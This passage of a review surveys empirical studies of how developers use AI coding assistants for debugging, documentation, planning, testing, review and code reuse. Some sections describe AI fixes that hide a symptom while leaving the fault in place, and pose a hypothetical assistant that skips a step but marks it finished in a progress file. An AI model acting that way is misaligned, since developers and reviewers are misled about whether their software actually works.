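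Many debugging exchanges, like this one, move from evidence of a failure to a proposed cause, an attempted fix and a new failure. Participant 6 supplied the evidence and caught the new failure, while ChatGPT proposed the cause and wrote the fix. The missing function showed that the fix was faulty, but ChatGPT could still have been right about the cause of the original error.

### Symptoms, logs and unnamed causes

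*Programming by Chat* analysed 74,998 messages that developers sent to editor assistants. In 14.77% of them, developers described a symptom, such as "table doesn't update until I refresh". In 8.84% they pasted an error log (text the computer produces when something fails), and in 3.76% they reported that an earlier fix had failed. Half of the messages with pasted logs were longer than 718 characters, while some follow-ups said only "still stuck".

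Developers rarely said what in the code might have caused the error. The researchers based this finding on reading sample messages. They gave no percentage because none of the study's labels covers proposing a cause.

The researchers describe this as delegating diagnosis: the developer reports what she saw and leaves the assistant to work out why it happened. They see a terse message as a low-risk gamble, because it saves her effort if the assistant finds the fault and she can add detail if it doesn't. A colleague would probably expect a fuller report.

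A developer who names no cause may still have one in mind. If she doesn't, she may not be skipping a rigorous diagnosis, since the developers Li and Coblenz studied theorised loosely. But she does skip the search through the code, which would have taught her some of what she needs to judge whether the fix makes sense. *Programming by Chat* warns that developers who ask the same assistant to diagnose the fault, explain the code and validate the result may have no independent check on its mistakes.

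Of the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages, 968 (19.9%) fell into a group the researchers call failure-driven debugging. These sessions typically began with a request for a change, and the change then caused unexpected behaviour. As the sessions went on, requests to write or change code fell from 32.31% of messages to 20.03%, and failure reports rose from 43.77% to 59.86%.

The last failure report in these sessions may have led to a fix that the developer never acknowledged. Only 2.65% of all messages in the collection confirmed that something had worked. The rise shows that error reports replaced other requests, but not how many faults remained at the end.

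### Which conversations help

GitHub issues show more clearly what happened afterwards, because other people can respond to a shared chat. In *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025) examined 686 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to in issues between January 2023 and April 2024, and judged 428 (62%) helpful.

A conversation counted as helpful if someone praised it, reacted with an appreciative emoji, used it to plan or explore solutions, or put its suggestion into the project. For 103 conversations with code suggestions but none of these signs, the researchers looked for similar code in later commits and found it for two of them. They counted the others as unhelpful, including 16 in languages their comparison tool couldn't handle.

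The study therefore mostly counted a lack of response as unhelpful. For 121 of the 258 unhelpful conversations, the issue had no clear sign of what was wrong with ChatGPT's answer. If all 121 had helped, the share of helpful conversations would rise from 62% to 80%. The study could also overstate how often ChatGPT helped, because an emoji may thank a colleague for trying, and developers had chosen to share these chats.

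ChatGPT was helpful in 66% of the 120 conversations that asked it to find or fix a bug. That is slightly above the average for all requests, but the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the difference may be chance. The figure was 63% for generating code, 57% for recommending or explaining tools and libraries, and 42% for explaining code, though only 26 conversations asked for that. ChatGPT did best on system design, where developers mostly wanted ideas and 31 of 33 conversations were helpful.

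The researchers also grouped the conversations by the kind of issue they appeared in. In issues about compilation errors and incompatible software, 67% of the conversations were helpful, compared with 60% in issues about debugging and testing. The researchers suggest that a compilation error is often a well-defined technical question, while other faults may depend on how the whole project behaves when it runs. This explanation is reasonable, but the gap is small enough that it could be chance.

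In unhelpful conversations, developers wrote 42% more words on average than in helpful ones and pasted in longer pieces of code. Helpful conversations contained more pieces of code. The number of error messages hardly differed, so it isn't clear that pasting in more of them would help. Developers were also more polite in helpful conversations. This doesn't show that brevity or politeness improved the answers, because people write more, and less politely, when the first answer is wrong.

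Invented functions like the one Participant 6 caught were a small part of the problem. Ehsani and colleagues found made-up information in 11 of the unhelpful conversations, only one of them about fixing a bug. Plain incorrect answers were much more common, with 54 cases overall, 13 of them in bug fixing.

### Information missing from the prompt

A wrong answer may result from an incomplete prompt. An earlier study, *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee, 2025), looked for missing or unclear information in 433 conversations from DevGPT. It found such gaps in 44.6% of the prompts linked to open issues but only 12.6% of those linked to closed ones.

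The most common gap in prompts was missing context, such as the developers' aim, their code, the error log or what they had already tried. One developer wanted a Python library to handle the computer being suspended but didn't explain what the library did or what it was built on. ChatGPT's answer used functions that didn't exist. Other prompts left out technical details such as the programming language, gave unclear instructions or mixed several problems together.

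Developers sometimes filled the gaps in context later. In closed issues, 25 of the 56 conversations that had lacked context at some point ended with no gaps, compared with 17 of 89 in open issues. One developer got the answer she needed after adding a description of her database tables.

In this comparison, a closed issue counts as one where ChatGPT helped and an open issue as one where it didn't. But a team can close an issue because someone found the answer elsewhere or nobody wants to pursue it, and an open issue may be harder to describe and solve. The gap labels seem fairly reliable. When the researchers relabelled 50 conversations without seeing whether the issue was open, they found additional gaps in only four.

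The researchers also built a statistical model to predict whether an issue was closed from features of the prompts, such as spelling mistakes and the length of the code. Their best version was right 62% of the time, but guessing "closed" every time would have been right 60.5% of the time, because 262 of the 433 conversations came from closed issues. Missing context may well matter, but these features are a poor way to detect it or to predict whether an issue will be closed.

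### Why sentiment is a weak measure of success

Das and colleagues classified GitHub conversations by purpose. Only four of the 51 debugging conversations (7.84%) had positive sentiment, compared with 47.37% of those about refactoring. The researchers interpret the low debugging figure as a sign of dissatisfaction with ChatGPT's answers.

They used a language model to score the emotional tone of each message, then combined the scores with a moving average that gives later messages more weight:

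new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average, where α = 2 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of turns. With two prompts, α is 2/3, so the second prompt determines two thirds of the developer's score. In Participant 6's dialogue, the first prompt reported an error and the second would be the message about the nonexistent function, so the dialogue would probably score as negative even if ChatGPT's last answer solved the problem.

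Debugging conversations start with something broken, and developers who get a working fix often leave without saying thanks, so their messages are likely to sound negative whether or not ChatGPT helps. Refactoring usually starts with code that works, which may explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

The method also had no neutral category. It classed 77.8% of the 1,152 conversations as negative, whereas Ehsani and colleagues, using a tool designed for software discussions, found that most of their 686 were neutral. In their data, negative sentiment was about equally common in helpful conversations (16%) and unhelpful ones (15%). Positive sentiment was somewhat more common in helpful conversations (18%) than in unhelpful ones (11%), but most helpful conversations had none.

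### An experiment with a stricter check

Neither tone nor the state of an issue shows whether a fix is right. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, used a stricter test. They gave programmers nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which code can include a precise statement of what each part must do. A program called a prover then checks mathematically, without running the code, whether it meets that statement for every permitted input. One of the faulty programs represented a 24-hour clock but accepted 24 as an hour.

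The 25 volunteers had up to two hours each and recorded their screens. The researchers had randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o mini or to work without AI, and nobody could use a search engine. The invitation didn't mention AI. Four people assigned to the AI group never took part, which left 10 with AI and 15 without.

Participants without AI generally solved more of the tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. The AI seemed to help people with less than five years' programming experience, while more experienced programmers did better without it. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the groups were small. GPT-4o mini is also far behind the models of late 2026, and Eiffel is an unusual language, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a developer would gain from AI today.

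It is more useful for showing how people get stuck. Some participants entered what the researchers call a hallucination loop, in which GPT-4o mini suggested a plausible fix, the prover rejected it, and the participant tried another version of the same bad idea. The prover caught every wrong fix, but it could only reject them, and some participants still didn't understand the fault after several attempts.

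Experienced programmers in the AI group sent an average of 4.9 prompts and used GPT-4o mini's output 0.9 times, while the others averaged 25 prompts and 10 uses. Huang and colleagues think experienced programmers recognise useful advice sooner, though these programmers may also have needed less help. The averages come from only ten people, and the number of prompts doesn't show how good the prompts were.

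Half of the AI group never copied code from an answer, and copied code ended up in a final version only once. The most successful participants gave GPT-4o mini both the code and the prover's output, then decided which suggestions to apply. Others insisted on a cause from the start, for example that the specification was wrong, and led GPT-4o mini in the wrong direction. It is therefore sometimes better to report a symptom without suggesting a cause, as many users of editor assistants do.

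### When the symptom disappears but the cause remains

Most developers have no prover and check a fix by running the program again. This often catches bad fixes that fail at once, like Participant 6's, but a fix can pass this check without removing the underlying fault. Huang and colleagues call a fix valid if the program runs and the observed failure is gone, and correct only if the fault is gone too.

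Suppose the shop's ordering program from the first section crashes on foreign addresses because it expects every postcode to be a number. An assistant could stop the crash by making the program skip any order whose postcode contains letters. The developer tests the fix with a British address, sees no error and moves on, unaware that the program is now losing orders.

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents on crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The agents stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches (proposed code changes) closely matched the kernel developers' own. Many of the other patches may still be good, because the comparison required the same structure and logic, and there is often more than one way to repair a fault.

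*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 GPT-4o patches that prevented a crash and judged ten plausibly correct. Seven changed the right functions without properly dealing with the cause, and 14 were wrong. More than two thirds therefore stopped the crash without properly fixing the bug. The sample is small and the model is old, so the proportion may be quite different for current agents.

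Some faults also appear only occasionally. If a fault crashes 10% of runs, the next run has a 90% chance of succeeding even if the developer changes nothing. There is still about a 7% chance that 25 runs in a row will succeed (0.9²⁵). The kernel benchmark therefore runs its crash test 25 times on each patch, but a developer may try only once or twice.

Automated tests catch more mistakes if they cover the right cases. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) analysed cases where AI failed to fix bugs introduced by earlier code changes. In 23.73% of these cases, the patch passed every test but was still wrong. One patch removed a check for whether a file existed, and no test covered the case where it did.

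*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) found that how well tests identified good fixes depended on the kind of fault. Tests were least reliable when the fault was a test whose result depended on the order in which tests ran, because the check tried only one order. For faults that people had reported, the share of patches that passed was only slightly higher than the share that were valid. But the agent produced a passing patch for only 25.6% of these faults, so even a small gap could mean that a fair proportion of the passing patches were invalid. The result is therefore only modest evidence that suitable tests can show whether a fix is good.

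*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that stops a security fault's trigger from working but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it hides the fault and gives false assurance. The shop might also be better off with a crash than with lost orders, because someone would notice the crash. The chat log would show an error report and a fix, perhaps followed by "works", so a researcher would have good reason to count the conversation as a success.

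## Documentation, planning, testing and review

Developers can check an AI's fix for a crash by running the program again, but they can't check a user guide, a plan or an opinion about their code that way. Whether anyone notices a mistake in these depends on who reads them and what the reader compares them with.

### Documentation for people

In June 2023, Tufano, Mastropaolo and colleagues searched GitHub for commits, issues and pull requests that mentioned ChatGPT (*Unveiling ChatGPT's Usage in Open Source Projects*, 2024). They found 233,988, mostly from projects that were building ChatGPT into a product. They kept those with phrases such as "ChatGPT to generate" and dropped little-known projects, which left 1,501 to read by hand. In 467 of these, a developer had used ChatGPT for the work.

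The researchers sorted the 467 cases into 45 tasks in seven groups, and a case could count towards several tasks. The largest groups were software quality (137 cases), new or improved features (110) and documentation (105). In 58 of the documentation cases, ChatGPT improved existing writing. In 38 it wrote something new, usually code comments but sometimes a user guide or a project's README.

Project owners sometimes objected to ChatGPT's code, but the researchers found no complaints about its documentation. They suggest that ChatGPT writes good prose, that contributors can judge prose more easily than code, and that mistakes in documentation usually do less harm. Readers may also have missed some mistakes, because a description of a setting that doesn't exist can look correct until someone tries to use the setting.

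The same group repeated the search in January 2025 for *Developers and Generative AI* (Tufano, Pepe and colleagues, 2026). They judged about 90% of the documentation cases successful, though developers probably report failures less often than successes. In one failure, a contributor who didn't know how to write some installation commands asked ChatGPT for them and proposed adding them to a project's instructions. The commands didn't work, and the project's maintainers rejected the change. A wrong explanation in the same document would have been harder to catch.

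Documentation can also become wrong if nobody updates it when the code changes. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests that coding agents had opened by August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The rate was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring, which often needs no new documentation. The researchers had no comparable figures for human developers. They also couldn't see comments inside the code, so the 63.2% figure doesn't measure how often agents failed to update documentation that needed it.

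### Documents for the AI's next session

Developers using editor assistants often ask for documents that the assistant can use later. In *Programming by Chat*, 6.85% of messages asked for documentation, commonly a plan, a list of requirements or a progress file with a name like TODO.md. The documents were mainly for the assistant, and one developer asked it to "create a prompt for the next chat to carry out all the next steps". Some were for people, such as architecture diagrams and summaries of what each part of the program does.

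These files are useful because a new chat starts without the previous conversation. They also let the developer see what the assistant has done without scrolling through a long record of edits and commands.

Coding agents also make heavy use of instruction files and plans. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) identified 3,033 occasions in 557 SWE-chat sessions when an agent read or wrote documentation. Standing instructions for agents accounted for 35.4% of them, and agents' own plans and notes for another 25.1%. Reference pages describing a library's commands, long a main subject of documentation research, accounted for only 1.3%. The study counted only files in the repository, so it missed anything an agent looked up on the web.

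*Programming by Chat* identifies a problem with plans that an AI writes from a brief request. The developer has to check that the plan says what she meant, and then that the assistant's work follows it. Suppose she wants an online shop to allow refunds for 30 days after delivery, but the plan says 30 days after the order, and the assistant builds that. If she asks it to compare the code with the plan, it can truthfully report that they match. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the plan with what she wanted, and she may be the only person who knows what that was.

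An assistant might also depart from a good plan, for example by skipping a step but marking it as finished in the progress file. The developer would then have to check the program itself. The researchers raise this double check as a possible problem but don't measure how often either mismatch occurs.

Some developers ask the assistant to check code against documents. One told it to check the implementation against "the requirements and design documents". However, Gao and Chen found no case in their logs of an agent explicitly doing this. Agents may have done it in their reasoning, which the logs don't capture. After consulting a document, agents ran a test within the next three actions only 0.5% of the time, compared with a usual rate of 2.2%.

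### Plans and design advice

Developers asked editor assistants what to do next, or how to design something, in 7.81% of messages. Of the sessions with at least four messages, 15.77% centred on planning and understanding. In those sessions, 20.99% of messages were about planning and 20.37% were about how the existing project worked. The mix of messages hardly changed between the start and end of a session, so these developers asked such questions throughout, not only before they started coding.

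At first, usually only the developer who asked for this advice sees it. As with the shop's order storage in the first section, a colleague may notice a poor design only if the reasoning comes up in review. In one pull request, a developer proposed daily backups to cloud storage, and the reviewer, with ChatGPT's help, started a discussion about how long to keep them. Other people could then see the advice and disagree with it.

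Most plans never become public in this way. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi et al., 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for plan files on 14 May 2026 and found 85, in only ten repositories. One repository held 66 of them, and a single contributor added 64 of those. The search covered only three folders named after particular tools, so it would have missed a TODO.md in a project's main folder.

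Of the 85 plans, 78 appeared in a single commit and were never revised. They typically listed steps, files to change and tests to run. None was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring possible designs. Developers may settle those questions in the chat before anyone writes a plan, as the planning sessions in *Programming by Chat* suggest. If so, the saved file contains the decision but not the options they rejected.

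### Tests written from the code they check

A computer can run a test and report whether it passes, but someone still has to decide what the right result is. In the 2023 GitHub search, Tufano and colleagues found 17 cases where developers had used ChatGPT to write tests. One contributor checked all of their generated tests by hand and reported that ChatGPT "got a few of them wrong or was testing impossible cases". It had also found an unusual case worth testing.

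If the AI infers the expected result from the code, it may copy the code's mistakes into the test. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the developer has written "more than £50". The AI could then write a test that checks that a £50 order is charged for delivery. That test would pass at first but fail when someone later corrected the code, which would make the correction look like a mistake.

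Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a language model writes tests that treat a fault as correct behaviour. They took 145 pull requests from three large scientific and data-analysis projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. The model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would fail if a developer fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the rest didn't distinguish the two versions.

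Even the few useful tests might be lost in practice. Existing tools of this kind repair or discard any test that fails on the code they are given, including tests that fail because they expose a fault. The researchers kept the failing tests to count them.

The experiment simulated a developer who accepts tests without reading them, and it used artificial faults, so its percentages are not estimates for careful teams. A written description of what the program should do gives the AI more than the code to work from. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that such descriptions helped tests catch more faults, though perhaps only slightly more, and that people still had to check the tests' expected results.

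### Asking for a review

*Programming by Chat* divides developers' requests into seven groups. Requests to evaluate something were the rarest, at 3.99% of messages. In 2.74% of messages, developers asked the assistant to inspect code by reading it, with questions such as "Is the current implementation correct in this form?" In 1.26%, they asked it to examine test results or the output of a running program. Nearly half of the messages about output also told the assistant to run something, so it both ran the check and interpreted the result.

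The 3.99% doesn't measure how much checking developers did, because they could run the program themselves, and a request to write a test would probably count as code authoring.

Review looks far more common in *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?*, which examined 155 shared conversations from 139 merged pull requests. The researchers started with 302 and removed those that had missing or broken links, were not in English or had not been reviewed by anyone else. They sorted the requests to ChatGPT into 14 types and applied these labels 163 times, because some conversations contained more than one type.

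| Group | Types of request | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | How-to code (30), automating changes (20), adding a feature (11) | 61 |
| Code review | Fixing bugs and warnings (18), optimising or refactoring (13), explaining code (8), testing or debugging (5), analysing performance (2) | 46 |
| Information | Technical explanation (24), technical support (10), coding conventions (5), policy (3) | 42 |
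| Text review | Grammar and wording (10), formatting (4) | 14 |

Of all the requests, 46 (28%) are labelled code review. In 31 of these, developers wanted ChatGPT to repair or improve the code. In the other 15, about 9% of all requests, they asked it to explain, test or assess code.

Reviewers as well as authors used ChatGPT. One reviewer asked it whether new code would give noticeably different results from the previous version, and used the answer to suggest changes. Another asked it for commands to test a script that the author hadn't tested, and posted the commands in the discussion.

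The 14 requests about text mostly concerned documentation or web pages. One developer pasted two versions of a table and asked which would look better in a README. Conversations about text or information generally took fewer prompts than those about generating code. Text may be easier for ChatGPT, but a developer is also less likely to send another prompt to fix a mistake in a paragraph, because it won't stop her program from running.

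Every pull request in the sample had a reviewer, so at least one other person could question what ChatGPT contributed. The sample excludes changes that the project rejected, which probably contain ChatGPT's worst advice.

In both of their searches, Tufano and colleagues found projects that had ChatGPT automatically review every proposed change, usually to give a quick first opinion before a person looked at it.

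### When one system writes, explains and judges

*Programming by Chat* warns that a developer who has the same assistant write, explain and judge her code may have no independent check on it. If the assistant misunderstood a refund rule when writing the code, it may repeat the mistake in the explanation and the review. All three would then agree because they rest on the same reading of her request.

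We can't tell from the logs how often this leads to an undetected mistake. Experiments on AI reviewers give some idea of how much review helps. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming-contest problems, then had each model review and correct its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could read the problem and the solution but couldn't run any code.

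| Who wrote it | Who reviewed it | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

Self-review can therefore help, as it did for GPT-5.5, but review by a second model can do harm. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions while fixing three wrong ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers also tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. The contest problems came with complete written requirements, but a developer's vague request gives the reviewer much less to judge the code by.

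Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, lists four ways to make a review more independent. The reviewer can have no access to the conversation that produced the code, have no memory of earlier reviews, hold a role that isn't subordinate to the author's, or be a different model from the author. Song planted 150 errors in 30 items written by one model, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by that model, each in a new chat, found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%.

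The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Opening a new chat made little difference by itself. Song also discarded one set of results of doubtful origin and had no raw output for the other same-model reviews. The experiment is weak evidence about which arrangement is best, but even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

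A stronger check doesn't depend on the assistant's understanding of the request. For the refund rule, the developer could write down, before seeing any code, that a customer whose parcel arrived 29 days ago gets a refund and one whose parcel arrived 31 days ago doesn't. She could then run both cases, using parcels that took a week to arrive. A colleague who knows the rule could also read the code. The assistant can still run the tests, as long as it doesn't choose the expected answers or change them when a test fails.

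### What leaves a trace

Tufano and colleagues point out that their method misses developers who used ChatGPT without mentioning it. Whether a use appears in a repository also depends partly on the tool. When they extended their search to GitHub Copilot, 29,114 pull requests matched their phrases. Copilot had written the description in 28,004 of these (96%), and its standard wording made them easy to identify. If a developer asks a chatbot to polish a description and pastes in the result, the text has no such wording.

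Between the 2023 and 2025 searches, ChatGPT's recorded use for refactoring, code review and code comments fell, while its use for debugging and learning rose. The researchers think developers may have moved the first group of tasks to assistants inside their editors. But the share of cases that came from issues also rose, from 31% to 53%, and nearly all the debugging and learning cases came from issues. That larger share may explain some of the change.

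Deleted plans, discarded tests and advice that doesn't change the code normally leave no trace in a repository. If a developer asks a chatbot to review her code, is told it is fine and submits it unchanged, the repository looks the same as if she had never asked.

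## Measuring how far answers are used

A developer can rely entirely on an answer without copying any of it, but researchers usually measure what is easier to find. They search a project for code that matches the AI's, count how many of an agent's lines reach a commit, look for messages in which developers object, or ask developers what they do. These methods can give very different results, even for similar work.

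*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a more direct method, often used in laboratory studies of advice. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards it. If a developer first thinks a job will take ten days, the AI says six and she settles on eight, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Researchers can rarely calculate either number from saved chats, because few include a first opinion.

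### Looking for ChatGPT's code in commits

Das and colleagues also searched for ChatGPT's code in the projects behind all 1,152 conversations they collected, which came from 1,012 GitHub issues. The conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results describe an early period of AI use.

Only 360 of the issues had linked commits. For these, the researchers put the lines developers had added in one file and ChatGPT's code in another, then compared the files with CPD, a tool that detects clones (pieces of code that closely resemble each other). CPD splits code into tokens, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets, and looks for matching runs of them. The researchers set the minimum match length at 50 tokens, as earlier research had recommended. A line such as `total = price * quantity` has five tokens, so a match needs about ten lines of that length.

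CPD found ChatGPT's code in 46 of the 360 issues (12.78%), and the researchers sorted these matches by hand into three standard types. In 21 issues (5.83%), the code was a type 1 clone, identical except for spacing, layout and comments. The researchers count this code as unchanged. Another nine issues had type 2 clones, which differ only in names or fixed values, such as `total` renamed to `order_total`. The other 16 had type 3 clones, in which someone had added, removed or changed whole statements.

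The 12.78% leaves out the 652 issues without linked commits. The 46 issues with a match are only 4.5% of all 1,012. That figure probably understates reuse, because a developer can commit ChatGPT's code without linking the commit to the issue. About a quarter of the conversations contained no code from ChatGPT, so they could never produce a match. If that was also true of the 360 issues with linked commits, about 272 had code to reuse, and developers reused it in roughly 17% of them, rather than 12.78%.

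About 70% of the 46 cases involved refactoring, and Das and colleagues conclude that developers rely on ChatGPT more to improve code than to write it from scratch. They may be right, but the method is biased towards refactoring, because a refactored answer repeats much of the code the developer pasted in. If the developer hadn't yet committed that code, CPD could match the developer's own lines and count them as ChatGPT's.

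The paper's results for individual programming languages are less reliable. The reuse rate for C++ is 51.85% in a table but 59.25% in the text.

### Short code and good advice

If a developer learns from ChatGPT's answer that the shop's free-delivery rule says "more than £50" instead of "£50 or more", she only has to change one symbol. A search for 50 matching tokens can't find that fix, but the researchers needed some minimum length because short pieces of code often match by coincidence. The search also can't find code that she deleted on ChatGPT's advice, because the researchers compared only added lines.

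In *PatchTrack*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2025) used a much more sensitive method that compares single tokens, and checked 230 of its classifications by hand. They examined 285 merged pull requests in which developers had shared a ChatGPT conversation. Some of ChatGPT's code appeared in 116 of them (40.7%). In another 63 (22.1%), ChatGPT had suggested code but none of it appeared, and in 106 (37.2%) it had suggested none. Developers therefore used some of the code in about 65% of the pull requests for which ChatGPT had suggested any.

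The difference between 12.78% and 40.7% comes partly from the matching method and partly from where the researchers looked. A merged pull request always contains a change that the project accepted, whereas many issues lead to no such change. A stricter definition of use also lowers the rate. Tufano and colleagues summarise earlier research in which the merged code exactly copied ChatGPT's in only 16.8% of pull requests.

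When developers used ChatGPT's code, they kept a median of 25% of it. Keeping a small share doesn't necessarily mean the answer was poor. One developer wanted to remove leading spaces from text, and ChatGPT wrote a 31-line program around a short function that did it. The developer took the seven lines with the function and left out the rest, which the project didn't need.

Some developers followed ChatGPT's advice without copying any code, so a search for copied code would find no reuse. One reviewer used ChatGPT to criticise the variable name `pricingFrequencyClicked`, which suggested an action when the variable stored a choice. The code's author changed it to `selectedPricingFrequency`. Another developer used ChatGPT to choose between two accessibility labels for an image. A third asked how to make GitHub show a file as renamed instead of deleted and replaced, then followed the instructions.

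Das and colleagues also found that developers had reused code in 39 of the 220 issues with GPT-3.5 conversations (17.7%) but only 7 of the 140 with GPT-4 conversations (5%). The researchers conclude that GPT-4's code was no more reliable than GPT-3.5's. But developers had chosen which model to use, and those with GPT-4 may have worked on different projects or asked for different things.

For example, suppose developers reuse code in 30% of refactoring issues and 5% of others, whichever model they use. If refactoring makes up 40% of the GPT-3.5 issues and 10% of the GPT-4 issues, the reuse rates are 15% for GPT-3.5 and 7.5% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 appears twice as good even though the model made no difference. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to assign similar requests to the two models at random.

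### How much of an agent's code reaches a commit

When developers use a coding agent, a record of every edit lets researchers trace where each line came from. Baumann and colleagues have such records for SWE-chat, their collection of almost 18,000 agent sessions linked to commits. They replayed the agents' edits in order, marked each line an agent had added, and checked which of those lines were in the commit.

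By September 2026, 59.4% of all the code that agents produced had reached a commit. The figure is 65.4% if lines that an agent wrote and then replaced itself are excluded. For example, if an agent writes 100 lines and replaces ten of them, and the developer commits 60, the first measure is 60% and the second is about 67%. The first is better for judging wasted effort, and the second for judging how much of the agent's final code the developer kept.

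These figures come from the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to particular commits, leaving out sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. The researchers also examined 100 deletions by hand to see whether developers had reused the deleted code in another form. The code didn't reappear in 92 cases, came back with few changes in four, and was somewhat similar to the committed code in another four. The method therefore misses some reuse of deleted code, but probably not much.

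Baumann and colleagues divide sessions into three modes by who wrote the committed code. They call the last one in the table "vibe coding".

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agents' code that reached commits | Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | New security warnings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 25.0% | Not applicable | $1.33 | 0.12 |
| People and agents | 33.9% | 55.9% | $0.92 | 0.15 |
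| Agents, at least 99% | 41.1% | 65.0% | $2.71 | 0.47 |

In a quarter of sessions, none of the committed code came from the agent. Developers used it in these sessions for tasks such as understanding code, debugging and git. They may have depended heavily on its answers, but their reliance would be zero if measured by lines of code.

*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure that could include this kind of help. It simulates how a person would have done the AI-assisted steps alone, then calculates the fraction of work the AI saved. An explanation that saves a developer an afternoon of reading would count for a lot. But the result depends on how realistic the simulation is, and a wrong answer can save as much work as a correct one until someone discovers the mistake.

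### Better code or less scrutiny

Developers kept more of the agents' code when agents wrote nearly everything (65.0%) than when people wrote some of the code too (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have been better suited to the task, or that developers may have looked at it less carefully. It isn't possible to tell which from the percentages alone.

Part of the difference also comes from how they define the modes. If a developer deletes half of an agent's code and writes her own replacement, her session moves from the last row of the table to the middle one. The last row therefore excludes many of the sessions in which people replaced the agent's work by hand.

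Developers may also have kept more code between April and September partly because they scrutinized it less. Over the eight months of data, the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything grew from under 20% in February to over 50%, so developers may have become more willing to accept the agents' work.

Other researchers track code after it is added to a project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 repositories and found that code written by agents didn't change sooner than code written by people. With each pull request weighted equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a person's to change at any given moment. But a line may stay the same because it works well or because nobody has looked at the file again.

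The result can also depend on the calculation. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same projects in 88 ways. For Devin, an agent that works largely by itself, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed its code changing sooner than human code. Those comparisons treated every line as independent, but lines in one project often change together. Once the researchers allowed for that, only three of the 22 still showed a difference. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, and the choice of analysis changed the size of that difference but almost never its direction.

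### Security warnings in committed code

If developers kept more code because they examined it less, more faults might get through. Baumann and colleagues looked for security faults with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns. They ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted new warnings in files the commit had changed. Commits written almost entirely by agents added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate for commits written only by people.

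This is a reason for caution, but the comparison has weaknesses. Code that triggers a warning may not be exploitable. A third of the new warnings also came from one rule, which flags automated GitHub tasks that use someone else's tool under a label the tool's owner can later attach to different code. If developers who rely on agents set up more of these tasks, that rule could account for part of the gap.

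The number of lines is a bigger problem. The overall rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the 0.12 for people alone. If the overall rate combines all the added lines, agent-written commits contributed at most about 6% of them, although these commits came from 41.1% of sessions. The human-only commits would then have been far larger. Some may have added copied libraries or generated files in bulk, which could lower the warning rate even if people wrote no safer code.

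### What counts as pushback

Developers' replies to an agent also show what they think of its work. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. The pushback rate was about the same whether agents wrote all of the committed code or none of it, so developers who left the coding to agents still gave them directions.

Baumann and colleagues define pushback broadly, including reports that something failed, requests to undo a change, and messages such as "on second thought, skip the tests". In the last case, the developer has changed her mind and the agent may have done exactly what she asked, so the 45.7% is not an error rate.

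A language model identified the pushback, and its labels matched people's on 79 of 100 test messages. If the 21% error rate holds for the whole collection, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to about 67%, if every mistake was a missed case. The mistakes probably went both ways, which would put the true rate much closer to the measured 45.7%, but a small change from one month to the next could easily come from labelling errors.

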